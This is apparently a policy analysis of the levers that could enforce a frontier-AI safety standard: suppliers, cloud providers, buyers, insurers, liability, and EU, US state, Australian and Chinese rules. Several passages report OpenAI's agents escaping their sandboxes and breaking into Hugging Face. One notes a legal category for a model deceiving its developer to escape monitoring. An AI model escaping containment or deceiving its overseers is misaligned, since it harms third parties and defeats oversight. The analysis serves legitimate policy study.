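Such a judge would have considerable discretion, and developers could fairly complain that they didn't know in advance what would pass. Publishing the judge's decisions would help, because later applicants could see what had passed. Some uncertainty would remain, but developers already face uncertainty when their own executives decide at the last minute whether a model is safe enough.

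The objection that the science is too immature applies to some requirements but not others. Nobody can yet write a dependable pass mark for alignment, and METR's figures are a reason not to rely on any single number for capability. But a standard can still set a deadline for incident reports, a minimum level of security, the access that outside testers must get, and the rank of the person who signs. Developers could adopt those parts now at a cost they can estimate, and for those parts a working replacement exists, or nearly does.

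The reply also depends on who controls the annex, because whoever can update a test can also make it easier without changing the text of the standard.

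## Suppliers, customers and insurers with power over AI developers

Browser makers were able to retire SHA-1 because every website needed browsers to accept its certificate. Frontier AI developers similarly need suppliers of chips and data centres to train their models, and customers to pay for using them. Any supplier or customer they can't do without could demand a safety certificate before doing business, without a new law.

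A supplier, customer or insurer would also need a reason to enforce the standard. Browser makers gained from a safer web, because people who trust websites use browsers more. A company that sells computing power earns more when developers train more, whether or not they train safely. The table therefore adds motive to the conditions for a binding deadline. It omits the condition that a working replacement exists, because the standard is only partly written no matter who enforces it.

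| Possible enforcer | Control of something developers need | Sight of who complies | Ability to bear a cut-off | No easy way round | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers and their suppliers | Strong | Weak | Weak | Strong at TSMC and ASML, partial at Nvidia | Weak |
| Cloud companies | Strong, except over developers with their own data centres | Partial | Weak | Partial | Mixed |
| Business customers | Weak unless many act together | Weak without a certificate | Partial | Weak | Moderate |
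| App stores | Partial | Weak | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| US government as buyer | Partial | Strong for models it buys | Fairly strong | Partial | Changes with the government |
| Insurers | Weak unless cover is compulsory | Partial | Strong | Weak | Strong, up to the policy limit |

### Chip makers and their suppliers

Three companies dominate the supply of AI chips. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet light machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses those machines to make about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the chips that AI developers buy.

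If Nvidia refused to supply a developer, the developer could use chips designed by Google or Amazon, as Anthropic already does for much of its work. A refusal by TSMC would be much harder to get round, because it manufactures those chips too. But TSMC sells to chip designers and ASML sells to chip manufacturers, so neither deals with the developers. These two companies have the firmest control over the supply of chips but know the least about who ends up using them. Even Nvidia sells many of its chips to firms that assemble servers for someone else.

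A chip maker can attach conditions to a sale. In 2017 Nvidia changed the licence for the software that runs its cheaper gaming chips to forbid most uses in data centres. It did this to protect sales of its more expensive chips. Nvidia could similarly require a developer to hold a current safety certificate before buying the next generation of chips.

A refusal to sell chips would take time to hurt a developer, because the chips it already had would go on working. If the developer and its rivals started with equal computing power and the rivals doubled theirs every year, it would have half as much as they did after one year and a quarter after two. As with the browser makers' action against Entrust, existing customers would keep their service while the company's prospects got steadily worse.

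Nvidia would find it costly to refuse to sell chips to developers that reject the standard. In the quarter to July 2025, two direct buyers accounted for 39 per cent of its revenue. It has also invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so cutting off any of them would reduce the value of its stake. A refusal by such a dominant seller would probably also interest competition authorities, as Google's plan to remove third-party cookies from Chrome did.

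Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, doesn't want the company to force a safety standard on AI developers. At a meeting on AI hosted by King Charles in September, he argued that lawmakers should regulate products, as Stanciuc reported in *Regulate the products* (2026). He considers safety an engineering problem and thinks existing product-liability law covers the risks, according to РБК-Україна's *Закони не потрібні*. Critics replied that Nvidia benefits more than anyone from the AI boom and would lose sales if rules slowed the boom.

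Huang's opposition may already have had an effect. According to unnamed sources cited second-hand in 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, the White House had drafted an order on a public-private body to oversee AI, but the plan stalled after Huang and Mark Zuckerberg objected publicly.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* reports Huang saying that laboratories unable to contain their experiments would have to close and could face civil and criminal liability. He added, "I'm not against laws and regulations." Nvidia now owns Hugging Face, so it has some interest in preventing another attack like July's. But Huang expects the developers' own leaders to hold back unsafe products, which leaves Nvidia free to keep selling to all of them.

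### Cloud companies

Cloud companies, which rent out computers in their data centres, deal with developers more directly than chip makers do and can end a service quickly. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network, over violent posts. Parler was offline for about a month before it returned with another host. A frontier AI developer would find it much harder to switch providers, because few companies have tens of thousands of suitable chips to spare.

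In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed using this position. A cloud company would secure its data centres, keep records of large customers, verify what those customers were doing and act against any that broke the rules. Banks have a similar role in fighting money laundering. They check who their customers are and report suspicious payments, and governments fine them if they don't.

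The proposal breaks verification into several tasks. A cloud company first confirms who the customer is. It then works out from usage patterns, without reading the customer's data, what kind of job is running. Training usually keeps thousands of closely connected chips busy for weeks, while answering users' questions creates traffic that rises and falls during the day. Finally, the company estimates how much computing the job has used.

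A cloud company can estimate how much computation a customer has used from the number of chips, their effective speed and how long they ran. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and runs them for 90 days at 40 per cent of full speed. The total is about 3 × 10²⁵ calculations. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵, so the cloud company would know that this customer had probably exceeded the threshold. But if the customer split the job equally among four cloud companies, each would see less than 0.8 × 10²⁵ calculations, which is below the threshold. To detect such a run, cloud companies would need to pool their records or send them to a government.

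The amount of computing power a developer uses is also a poor measure of its safety. Measurements of it in July would not have shown that OpenAI's agents had left their sandboxes. A cloud company could enforce a rule that large training runs need a certificate, but someone else would have to inspect the developer and issue the certificate. This division of work would also give the cloud company less opportunity to favour developers it has ties to.

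Cloud providers may favour some AI developers over others because they have invested in them. Microsoft owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI after its restructuring in October 2025. Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and also rent it computers. Google competes with both developers through Google DeepMind. If Google suspended Anthropic's service over a missed deadline, it would lose a large customer and damage its own investment, but its own models would gain customers. Anthropic would therefore have good reason to doubt that Google had acted for the sake of safety. The losses would also give Google good reason not to suspend the service at all.

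Some developers don't depend on an outside cloud company. Google DeepMind trains on Google's chips in Google's data centres, and Meta and xAI have built large data centres of their own. A rule enforced only by cloud companies would be strictest for OpenAI and Anthropic, and would give both a reason to build more of their own data centres.

Heim and colleagues recognised that someone would have to regulate the cloud companies too. Cloud companies could be useful inspectors of computing power if the law required them to inspect, fined them for failing to do so, and placed the same duty on developers that own their data centres. Without that legal duty, they could still enforce a standard, but they would lose money by doing so.

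### Business customers and app stores

Customers have a better motive, because an unsafe model could harm a bank or hospital that relies on it. Large businesses already ask software suppliers for an independent auditor's report on their security, often a SOC 2 report, and many suppliers struggle to sell to them without one. Customers could ask AI developers for a safety certificate in the same way.

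A single customer has little influence, however. Suppose complying with the standard costs a developer $500 million a year, and the developer keeps 40 cents of each dollar of sales as profit. It would have to lose $1.25 billion in annual sales before not complying cost as much as complying. If a large bank spends $25 million a year on the developer's models, 50 such banks would have to leave together. Each would give up a model it liked, while most of the benefit went to people outside the bank. The customers would then wait for one another to act, much as the developers do.

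Security reports became common partly because they cost suppliers fairly little and the buyer's own data was at risk. Customers are likely to insist on the parts of a safety standard that protect them, such as prompt notice of a break-in. They have less reason to pay for careful handling of models that a developer uses only internally.

App stores can set terms for developers on behalf of millions of customers. In April 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Meta depended too heavily on iPhone users to leave, though it expected the change to cost it about $10 billion in revenue in 2022. The French competition authority later fined Apple €150 million over how it applied the rule, which Apple's own advertising business did not have to follow in the same way.

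Apple could require chatbot apps to have a safety certificate, and its business would survive losing any one of them. But people could still use a rejected chatbot on its developer's website, and businesses connect their software directly to the developer's computers. Apple's motive is also doubtful, since in January 2026 it agreed to base its Siri assistant on Google's models. Google runs the other main app store, and would be judging its own rivals if it imposed the same requirement.

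### Governments as buyers

A government that buys AI models can set conditions for its suppliers without passing a law that binds every developer. Under a US programme called FedRAMP, cloud services must pass a security assessment before federal agencies can use them for official data. A supplier that wants federal business has to make the improvements needed to pass, and its other customers then benefit from them. The US government has also used its purchases to influence how models behave. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's tests of truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

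The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic is the clearest test so far of how much pressure a buyer can put on a frontier developer. Most of the facts are undisputed and appear in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance after an 18-month check, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions on use with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. It thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare, and that existing law had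 not anticipated what AI could do in mass surveillance.

On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even if unrelated to the military.

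Many agencies cut off access within days. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about the consequences of dealing with it, and one partner moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. Anthropic estimated that the full ban could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled on 27 August that they were illegal. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon could choose another supplier, but the law Hegseth relied on did not let him stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work. She also doubted that officials feared sabotage. In the same week, Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential to national security, and on 4 March one of his under secretaries was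 still writing to Anthropic that a deal was "very close".

The Pentagon had also relied on a second law, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld its use of that law by two to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the first law covers the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a military system, while the second covers the risk from "any person". The court ruled that Anthropic fitted this wider definition because the way it trained Claude could stop the model from doing tasks the Pentagon considered permitted. The majority wrote that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore bar contractors from using Claude in their work for it,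 but other agencies can still buy Anthropic's products.

The case is not over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

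Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made a serious argument for the Pentagon's side, writing that a military cannot plan with confidence if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. Elected officials, rather than a company's executives, answer for military decisions. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, but a poor reason to forbid a contractor to use Claude for its payroll.

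The dispute suggests that a government's ordinary buying power over a large developer is modest. The Pentagon's own agreement was worth at most $200 million. The ban on contractors put billions at risk, but the Pentagon had no legal authority to impose it, and even that threat did not make Anthropic sign. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of the two laws, so companies had little experience of how far a government could go in using them.

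The dispute also shows why a developer might want its rivals to face the same rules. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon as the talks collapsed. Anthropic was in the position of the developer that adopted alone in the earlier worked example. A common standard containing the same two limits would have left the Pentagon with fewer alternatives. However, the texts now under discussion mostly cover testing and reporting, and let each developer decide which uses to permit.

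If the appeals court's reading stands, buying rules could conflict with a safety standard. For example, if the standard required developers to train models to refuse certain requests for help with cyberattacks, the Pentagon could treat that training as a supply chain risk, because it would limit what the models did on military systems. Unless the standard made an exception for authorised government work, developers would have to choose between complying with it and selling to the Pentagon.

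A government could also use the same power to support the standard. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers already test each new version of Claude before anyone uses it in operations, so they have inspectors and some experience. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. Making such reporting a condition of purchase would probably work better than a ban, since reporting is a small burden for a developer compared with losing the contract. But purchasing conditions depend on the priorities of whoever is in office, and an administration that demanded unrestricted models in February could hardly have enforced strict safety requirements a month later.

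### Insurers and liability

Insurers have a direct financial motive to prevent accidents. In 1894 American insurers began funding an electrical testing laboratory, later called Underwriters Laboratories, because they kept having to pay for fires in badly wired buildings. Manufacturers could put the laboratory's mark on products that passed its tests, and buyers and local officials came to expect the mark.

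In 2025 a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, published AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. Auditors test a company's agents against it, and the result helps an insurer decide whether to offer cover and at what price. This mainly suits businesses that sell or use agents, because they want to reassure their customers and many could not pay for a large loss themselves.

Other insurers have chosen to avoid the risk. Since January 2026, the organisation that drafts much of the standard wording for American business insurance has offered insurers optional clauses that exclude claims involving generative AI. Insurers have few past losses to base prices on, and they fear many claims at once. They can spread the risk of fire across thousands of buildings because the buildings rarely burn on the same day, but one fault in a popular model could harm thousands of customers at the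 same time.

An exclusion puts little pressure on a frontier developer, which can go without insurance and pay for smaller losses itself. An insurer also has no financial reason to prevent the part of a loss that it won't have to pay. If a policy pays at most $100 million, the insurer owes the same amount whether a disaster causes $1 billion or $10 billion in losses. The losses that most worry advocates of a common standard are far above any likely policy limit.

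Stronger liability could give developers more reason to comply. Card networks made shops without chip terminals pay for counterfeit fraud. A comparable rule could make developers without a safety certificate pay for all the damage their models cause, while certified developers would pay only if they had been careless.

How well this worked would depend on how often victims could trace their losses to the developer responsible. Suppose that certification costs a developer $20 million a year and would prevent $100 million of expected damage to other people. If victims can trace every loss, the developer saves money by certifying. If they can trace only one loss in ten, it expects to pay $10 million in damages without certification, which is less than certifying costs. It would certify only if they could trace more than 20 per cent of the damage. Charging an uncertified developer triple damages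 would lower that threshold to about 7 per cent, but raising the multiple has no effect once the damages exceed the company's assets.

Harm is easiest to trace to an AI developer where someone keeps good records. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion over pirated books it had downloaded, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 works. The claimants in that case could list the books, but someone whose bank account was emptied with the help of an AI model may never learn that a model was involved, or which developer made it. If the thief ran an open-weight model on his own computer, no developer has a record of it.

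The two break-ins by OpenAI's models in 2026 fall between these cases, because OpenAI itself identified its models as the source. Heavier liability alone would have given OpenAI a reason to keep quiet. A liability shift for AI would therefore also need mandatory incident reporting, with a penalty for concealment greater than the damages a company could hope to avoid.

July's attack is hard to reconcile with Huang's claim that product-liability law already covers the risks, because OpenAI was testing the agents internally and had not sold them to anyone. Hugging Face could still have sued for negligence, but it would have had to prove that OpenAI's precautions fell short of reasonable care, and no agreed standard defines reasonable care for such a test. A common safety standard would help courts even if nobody enforced it directly, because a developer that had ignored it would find its conduct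 harder to defend.

The European Union has made some claims easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume that the product was defective or that it caused the harm. But only individuals can claim under the directive, so it would not have helped Hugging Face.

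Insurance might cover larger disasters the way it does in nuclear power. Owners of American nuclear plants must buy private insurance, and if an accident at any plant costs more than its policy pays, all of them must contribute to a pool. The policy and the pool together provide about $16 billion. Each owner therefore has a financial interest in how carefully the others run their plants. A similar pool would give frontier developers a reason to care about rivals' accidents, which insuring only themselves does not. Developers could set one up voluntarily, but the most careful would be reluctant to share the cost of accidents caused by the least careful. Congress solved this problem for nuclear plants by making participation compulsory.

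## What governments can require of AI developers

The European Union and some American states already have binding rules for companies that train the largest AI models, and Australia has promised to follow. Six American companies have also accepted dates under the Accord, though no law enforces them. Congress made nuclear plant operators share the cost of one another's accidents, but no legislature has done the same with AI developers.

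| Rule | Whom it covers | Dates | What a holdout faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Anyone who puts such a model on the European market, with extra duties for the most powerful | August 2025 for new models, August 2027 for older ones | Fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and restriction or withdrawal of the model |
| EU duties on high-risk uses, such as hiring | Companies that supply or use the AI system | December 2027 or August 2028, after a postponement | Fines from national authorities |
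| California's SB 53 | Mainly developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million | January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| Australia's planned rules | Frontier AI companies that wish to operate there | None yet | "Significant penalties", so far unspecified |
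| The Accord | Its six signatories | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Nothing in law |

### Europe's fines and postponements

The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to document it, give business customers the information they need to use it, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. If training the model took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the Act's threshold for systemic risk, the developer must also test it for serious risks, reduce those risks, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents.

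These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, have outside experts test a model, and order a developer to fix any problems they find. It can also restrict a model's sale in Europe or have the model withdrawn. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger.

Suppose a developer has a turnover of $60 billion and would pay $500 million a year to comply. The maximum fine is $1.8 billion, so the fine alone makes compliance worthwhile if the developer sees more than a 28 per cent chance of paying it in a given year. The Commission can impose a fine without depriving European businesses of a model they rely on. Forcing a popular American model off the market would be much harder, because it would disrupt those businesses and because President Trump has threatened tariffs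 on countries whose digital rules hit American companies.

The Act gives little detail on how to carry out these duties, so the Commission asked independent experts to draft a code of practice. They finished in July 2025, after about ten months of drafting and comments from hundreds of organisations. The code sets precise deadlines that the Act lacks. For example, a developer must send a first report within two days of its model seriously disrupting critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach.

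Signing the code is optional. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Meta can still sell its models in Europe, but it has to show in some other way that it meets the same legal duties, and the Commission has said that companies that haven't signed may get more requests for information. This arrangement is sensible because it lets developers choose a different method while still holding them to the same duties.

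The July incident occurred in a gap in the Act, whose duties apply to companies that put a model on the European market. Signatories to the code are also expected to manage risks during development, but a developer that keeps a model inside an American laboratory may have no European obligations for that model.

Europe has been less firm about duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring. Most of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier delayed them to 2 December 2027. The same law delayed the duties for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028.

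The Commission's main argument for the delay was that the technical standards were unfinished. Companies could have complied without them, since following an official standard is the easiest way to prove compliance but not the only one. But each company would have had to work out for itself what the law required, and then perhaps redo that work once the standards appeared. The Commission first proposed that the countdown to the rules taking effect should start only when it had confirmed that the standards were ready, with the present dates as the latest possible. The European Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. They were probably right, because a date that depends on a committee's progress gives any company that dislikes the law a reason to slow the committee down. The US Congress made a similar mistake when it let slow sales of digital televisions delay the end of analogue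 broadcasting.

The dates for the duties on general-purpose models did not change. The code of practice already existed by then, so developers could not object that they lacked guidance.

### American states

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It must also give the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally, so SB 53 covers some of what European law may not.

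The law's definition of a critical incident is narrow. Most of its categories involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, and nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the break-in qualifies.

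New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows only 72 hours for an incident report. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits from 2028, which neither of the other two laws does. All three states regulate the same few companies, so a developer can reuse much of its compliance work from one state in the others.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine will not deter a developer that would save $500 million by ignoring a rule, even if the state proves several violations. The published framework may matter more, because injured parties can quote it in court. OpenAI already faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face break-in. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the complaint alleges that the company broke a state computer fraud law and that its agents' autonomy is no defence.

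Developers also have reason to doubt that the state laws will last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states with "onerous" AI laws. The Commerce Department's review to identify those laws was overdue by April, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits xAI and the Justice Department had brought against the original. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither a president nor a federal agency can cancel state laws without Congress.

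EPIC has a strong legal argument, but a threat can weaken a deadline without ever succeeding in court.

Companies object that each of the 50 states could write its own rules. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, warned at a conference in December that some services might leave states where compliance becomes too difficult (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A small firm might well do so, but OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco and could hardly leave California over a reporting duty.

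### What the Accord promises

The two-page Accord commits each company to four layers of control. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them independently, and a committee of independent board members receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

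On 3 December 2026 the signatories and the White House agreed on dates for this work. By the end of the month each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will implement the controls. CNA reported that the companies also "committed to having in place minimum internal standards" by 31 January 2027. They made a weaker commitment on the board committee, saying they "will aim" to have it meet by the same date.

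The Accord has no legal force. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. Duball found no mechanism for enforcing it. A signatory that has no auditor on 1 January would face bad publicity and perhaps pressure from the White House.

A company that advertises a safety commitment and breaks it could be deceiving its customers, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can punish. But the FTC would have to act, and Trump left it out when he named the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

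The Accord's dates are still useful. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". All six companies now have the same deadline for hiring an auditor, so none has to do it alone, and outsiders can easily see whether each has done it.

Each company sets its own "minimum internal standards", so they are not a common safety standard. One company might require staff to halt a test within 30 minutes of a severe alert and another by the next working day, and both would keep the promise. Audits don't remove this difference, because under the Accord the auditor checks only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. A developer that sets itself less demanding standards could therefore pass its audit more easily.

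The Accord starts from the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. It also says that the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. In December they agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group, and stressed the need for standards on auditing internal controls, according to TNOnline's *gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança*. The six companies will have begun to create a common standard if they publish one text in January, or at least give their auditors the same list of questions. Six separate documents would add to the company frameworks that already exist.

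### What Washington can enforce

The federal government has already used a power much stronger than any in the Accord. In June 2026 it applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, forcing the company to remove them from public access. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that often criticises the administration, called this an "emerging system of de facto licensing" without explicit authority from Congress.

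Officially, the government had asked for much less. An executive order signed on 2 June invited developers to let the government examine new models before release. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that the White House had cut this voluntary review from 90 days to 30. An expert quoted by CIO Dive pointed out that the order contained no licensing requirement or veto, but that other laws still let the government interfere with a release.

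The Anthropic case shows that the US government can quickly take away something a frontier developer needs. But a penalty changes behaviour only if companies know how to avoid it. The think tank says officials acted in near-total secrecy, so other developers could not learn which safeguards would have kept the two models on sale. Congress could solve this by passing a law that specifies the tests and the consequences of failing them.

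The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, has the most support of any bill so far. In June, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) described their first proposal, which would have stopped states from setting their own rules for three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected that "Three years is a lifetime in AI." The bill as introduced bars states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

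On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline under which federal law would set a minimum standard. States could keep laws that are at least as protective, and the federal standard would replace weaker ones. This would give developers one national date without undoing what California and New York have already done. It could also lead to disputes over which laws are more protective. If a state requires reports within 72 hours but defines incidents narrowly, a court might have to decide whether its law is at least as protective as a federal rule with a longer deadline and a wider definition.

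Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argues that Congress should regulate lightly because any bill will have to survive a veto. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override one.

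AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that sceptical Republicans could support guardrails, though the effort is likely to be difficult. Democrats also disagree about whether a new committee should handle AI, and incoming chairs are protecting their committees' jurisdictions. A federal deadline in 2027 looks possible but less likely than not. The Accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law, so its signatories would find it awkward to oppose a bill that did only that.

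### Whether one large market can set the rule

A common standard might not require a law in every country. The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread when global companies apply them everywhere. The EU has many rich consumers, who cannot be moved elsewhere, and strict rules that its officials are able to enforce. A company that wants to sell to those consumers must comply in the EU, and it will comply everywhere if making one product is cheaper than making two. Apple's limit on how long website certificates stay valid was a private company's rule, but it spread for the same reason.

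A developer facing a strict rule in one market can follow it everywhere, follow it only there, or leave that market. Suppose it makes $1 billion a year there. If the rule requires a $50 million audit that covers the whole company, the developer will pay for it, and customers elsewhere will benefit. If the rule instead requires a two-month delay before release, delaying a model worldwide might cost $1.5 billion, while delaying it only in that market would cost about $170 million. The developer will therefore release on time everywhere else. If the local delay cost more than $1 billion, perhaps because business customers would switch permanently to a rival, the developer would leave the market.

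The Brussels effect depends on whether a company can follow different rules in different countries. A developer stores a model's parameters in the same place whoever its customers are, so better security protects everyone. It also trains a model once, and the tests it runs during training apply to every copy. But it can easily vary filters, features and release dates by country. Europe can probably improve how developers secure and test their models worldwide, but it has little power to delay a release in America.

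Developers have withheld products from Europe before. Google launched its Bard chatbot in about 180 countries in May 2023 but did not offer it in the EU until July. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its new multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulators. Both restrictions were temporary or partial, and privacy law concerned the developers more than the AI Act did.

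Italy had more success in 2023. Its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country at the end of March. OpenAI restored access within a month, after adding an age check, clearer privacy notices and a form, offered across the EU, for people who objected to the use of their data for training. A medium-sized country was able to win changes that reached users elsewhere in the EU, probably because they cost OpenAI little.

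Australia will test how small a market can be and still impose requirements on frontier AI developers. On 10 November its government announced rules for any frontier AI company that wants to operate there. These companies would have to secure their models at every stage, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish a safety framework and adapt as the standards change. A new regulator would enforce the rules with help from the Australian AI Safety Institute. The government has not yet defined "frontier company" or "rapidly", or set a start date or the size of the penalties, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

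Australia has about 28 million people, so it can't threaten a developer with a large loss of sales. But most of its proposed duties resemble those in Europe and California, so a company that already meets those would have little extra work to do, and leaving to avoid explaining a break-in would look bad. Australia also has space and renewable energy for data centres, and The Straits Times notes that OpenAI is involved in building a very large one outside Sydney.

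Australia could improve on the American state laws by widening the limits on how its government may use what a company voluntarily reports about an incident. Developers would then have less to lose by reporting early. A parliamentary committee recommended wider limits, and a separate review of OpenAI's break-in recommended exploring similar protection. The government accepted the review's recommendation. The protection should not cover an incident that a company has hidden, or it would reward the behaviour that led to the review.

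The Brussels effect grows stronger when countries copy one another's requirements for AI developers, because each copy increases the sales a developer would risk by not complying but adds little to the cost of compliance. The effect is weakest on companies that sell little in any of these countries.

### Chinese developers and open-weight models

Several of the most capable models outside the United States are Chinese, and many of these are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to run. The research group Epoch AI estimated early in 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. In late September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis with a score of 58, while the Chinese company Xiaomi claimed about 46 for its newest open-weight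 model. The gap is real but not very wide, although Xiaomi chose the comparison and a single index cannot measure how dangerous a model is.

The time it takes for open-weight models to catch up limits what any Western rule can achieve. Suppose American developers restrict a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, and an equally good open-weight model appears seven months later. The restriction gives software makers seven months to repair the flaws, which is useful only if they use the time.

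Western governments have little power over Chinese AI companies. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from the Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the model. The EU's rules formally apply to a powerful open-weight model offered in Europe, but a developer with no European offices and few European sales can ignore a fine. The Commission could pressure websites that distribute the model's files or cloud companies that run it. This would stop most businesses from using the model but do little to stop criminals who run it on their own computers.

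Remedies applied after release also fail for open-weight models, so rules for these models have to work before publication. A company can withdraw a faulty model from its own servers, but it cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied, and those people can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

In December 2026 DeepSeek published its own safety conditions, under which it may restrict open releases of its models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. If a model is at or beyond the frontier in one of these areas, DeepSeek may keep the weights private unless its own analysis finds a documented margin of safety.

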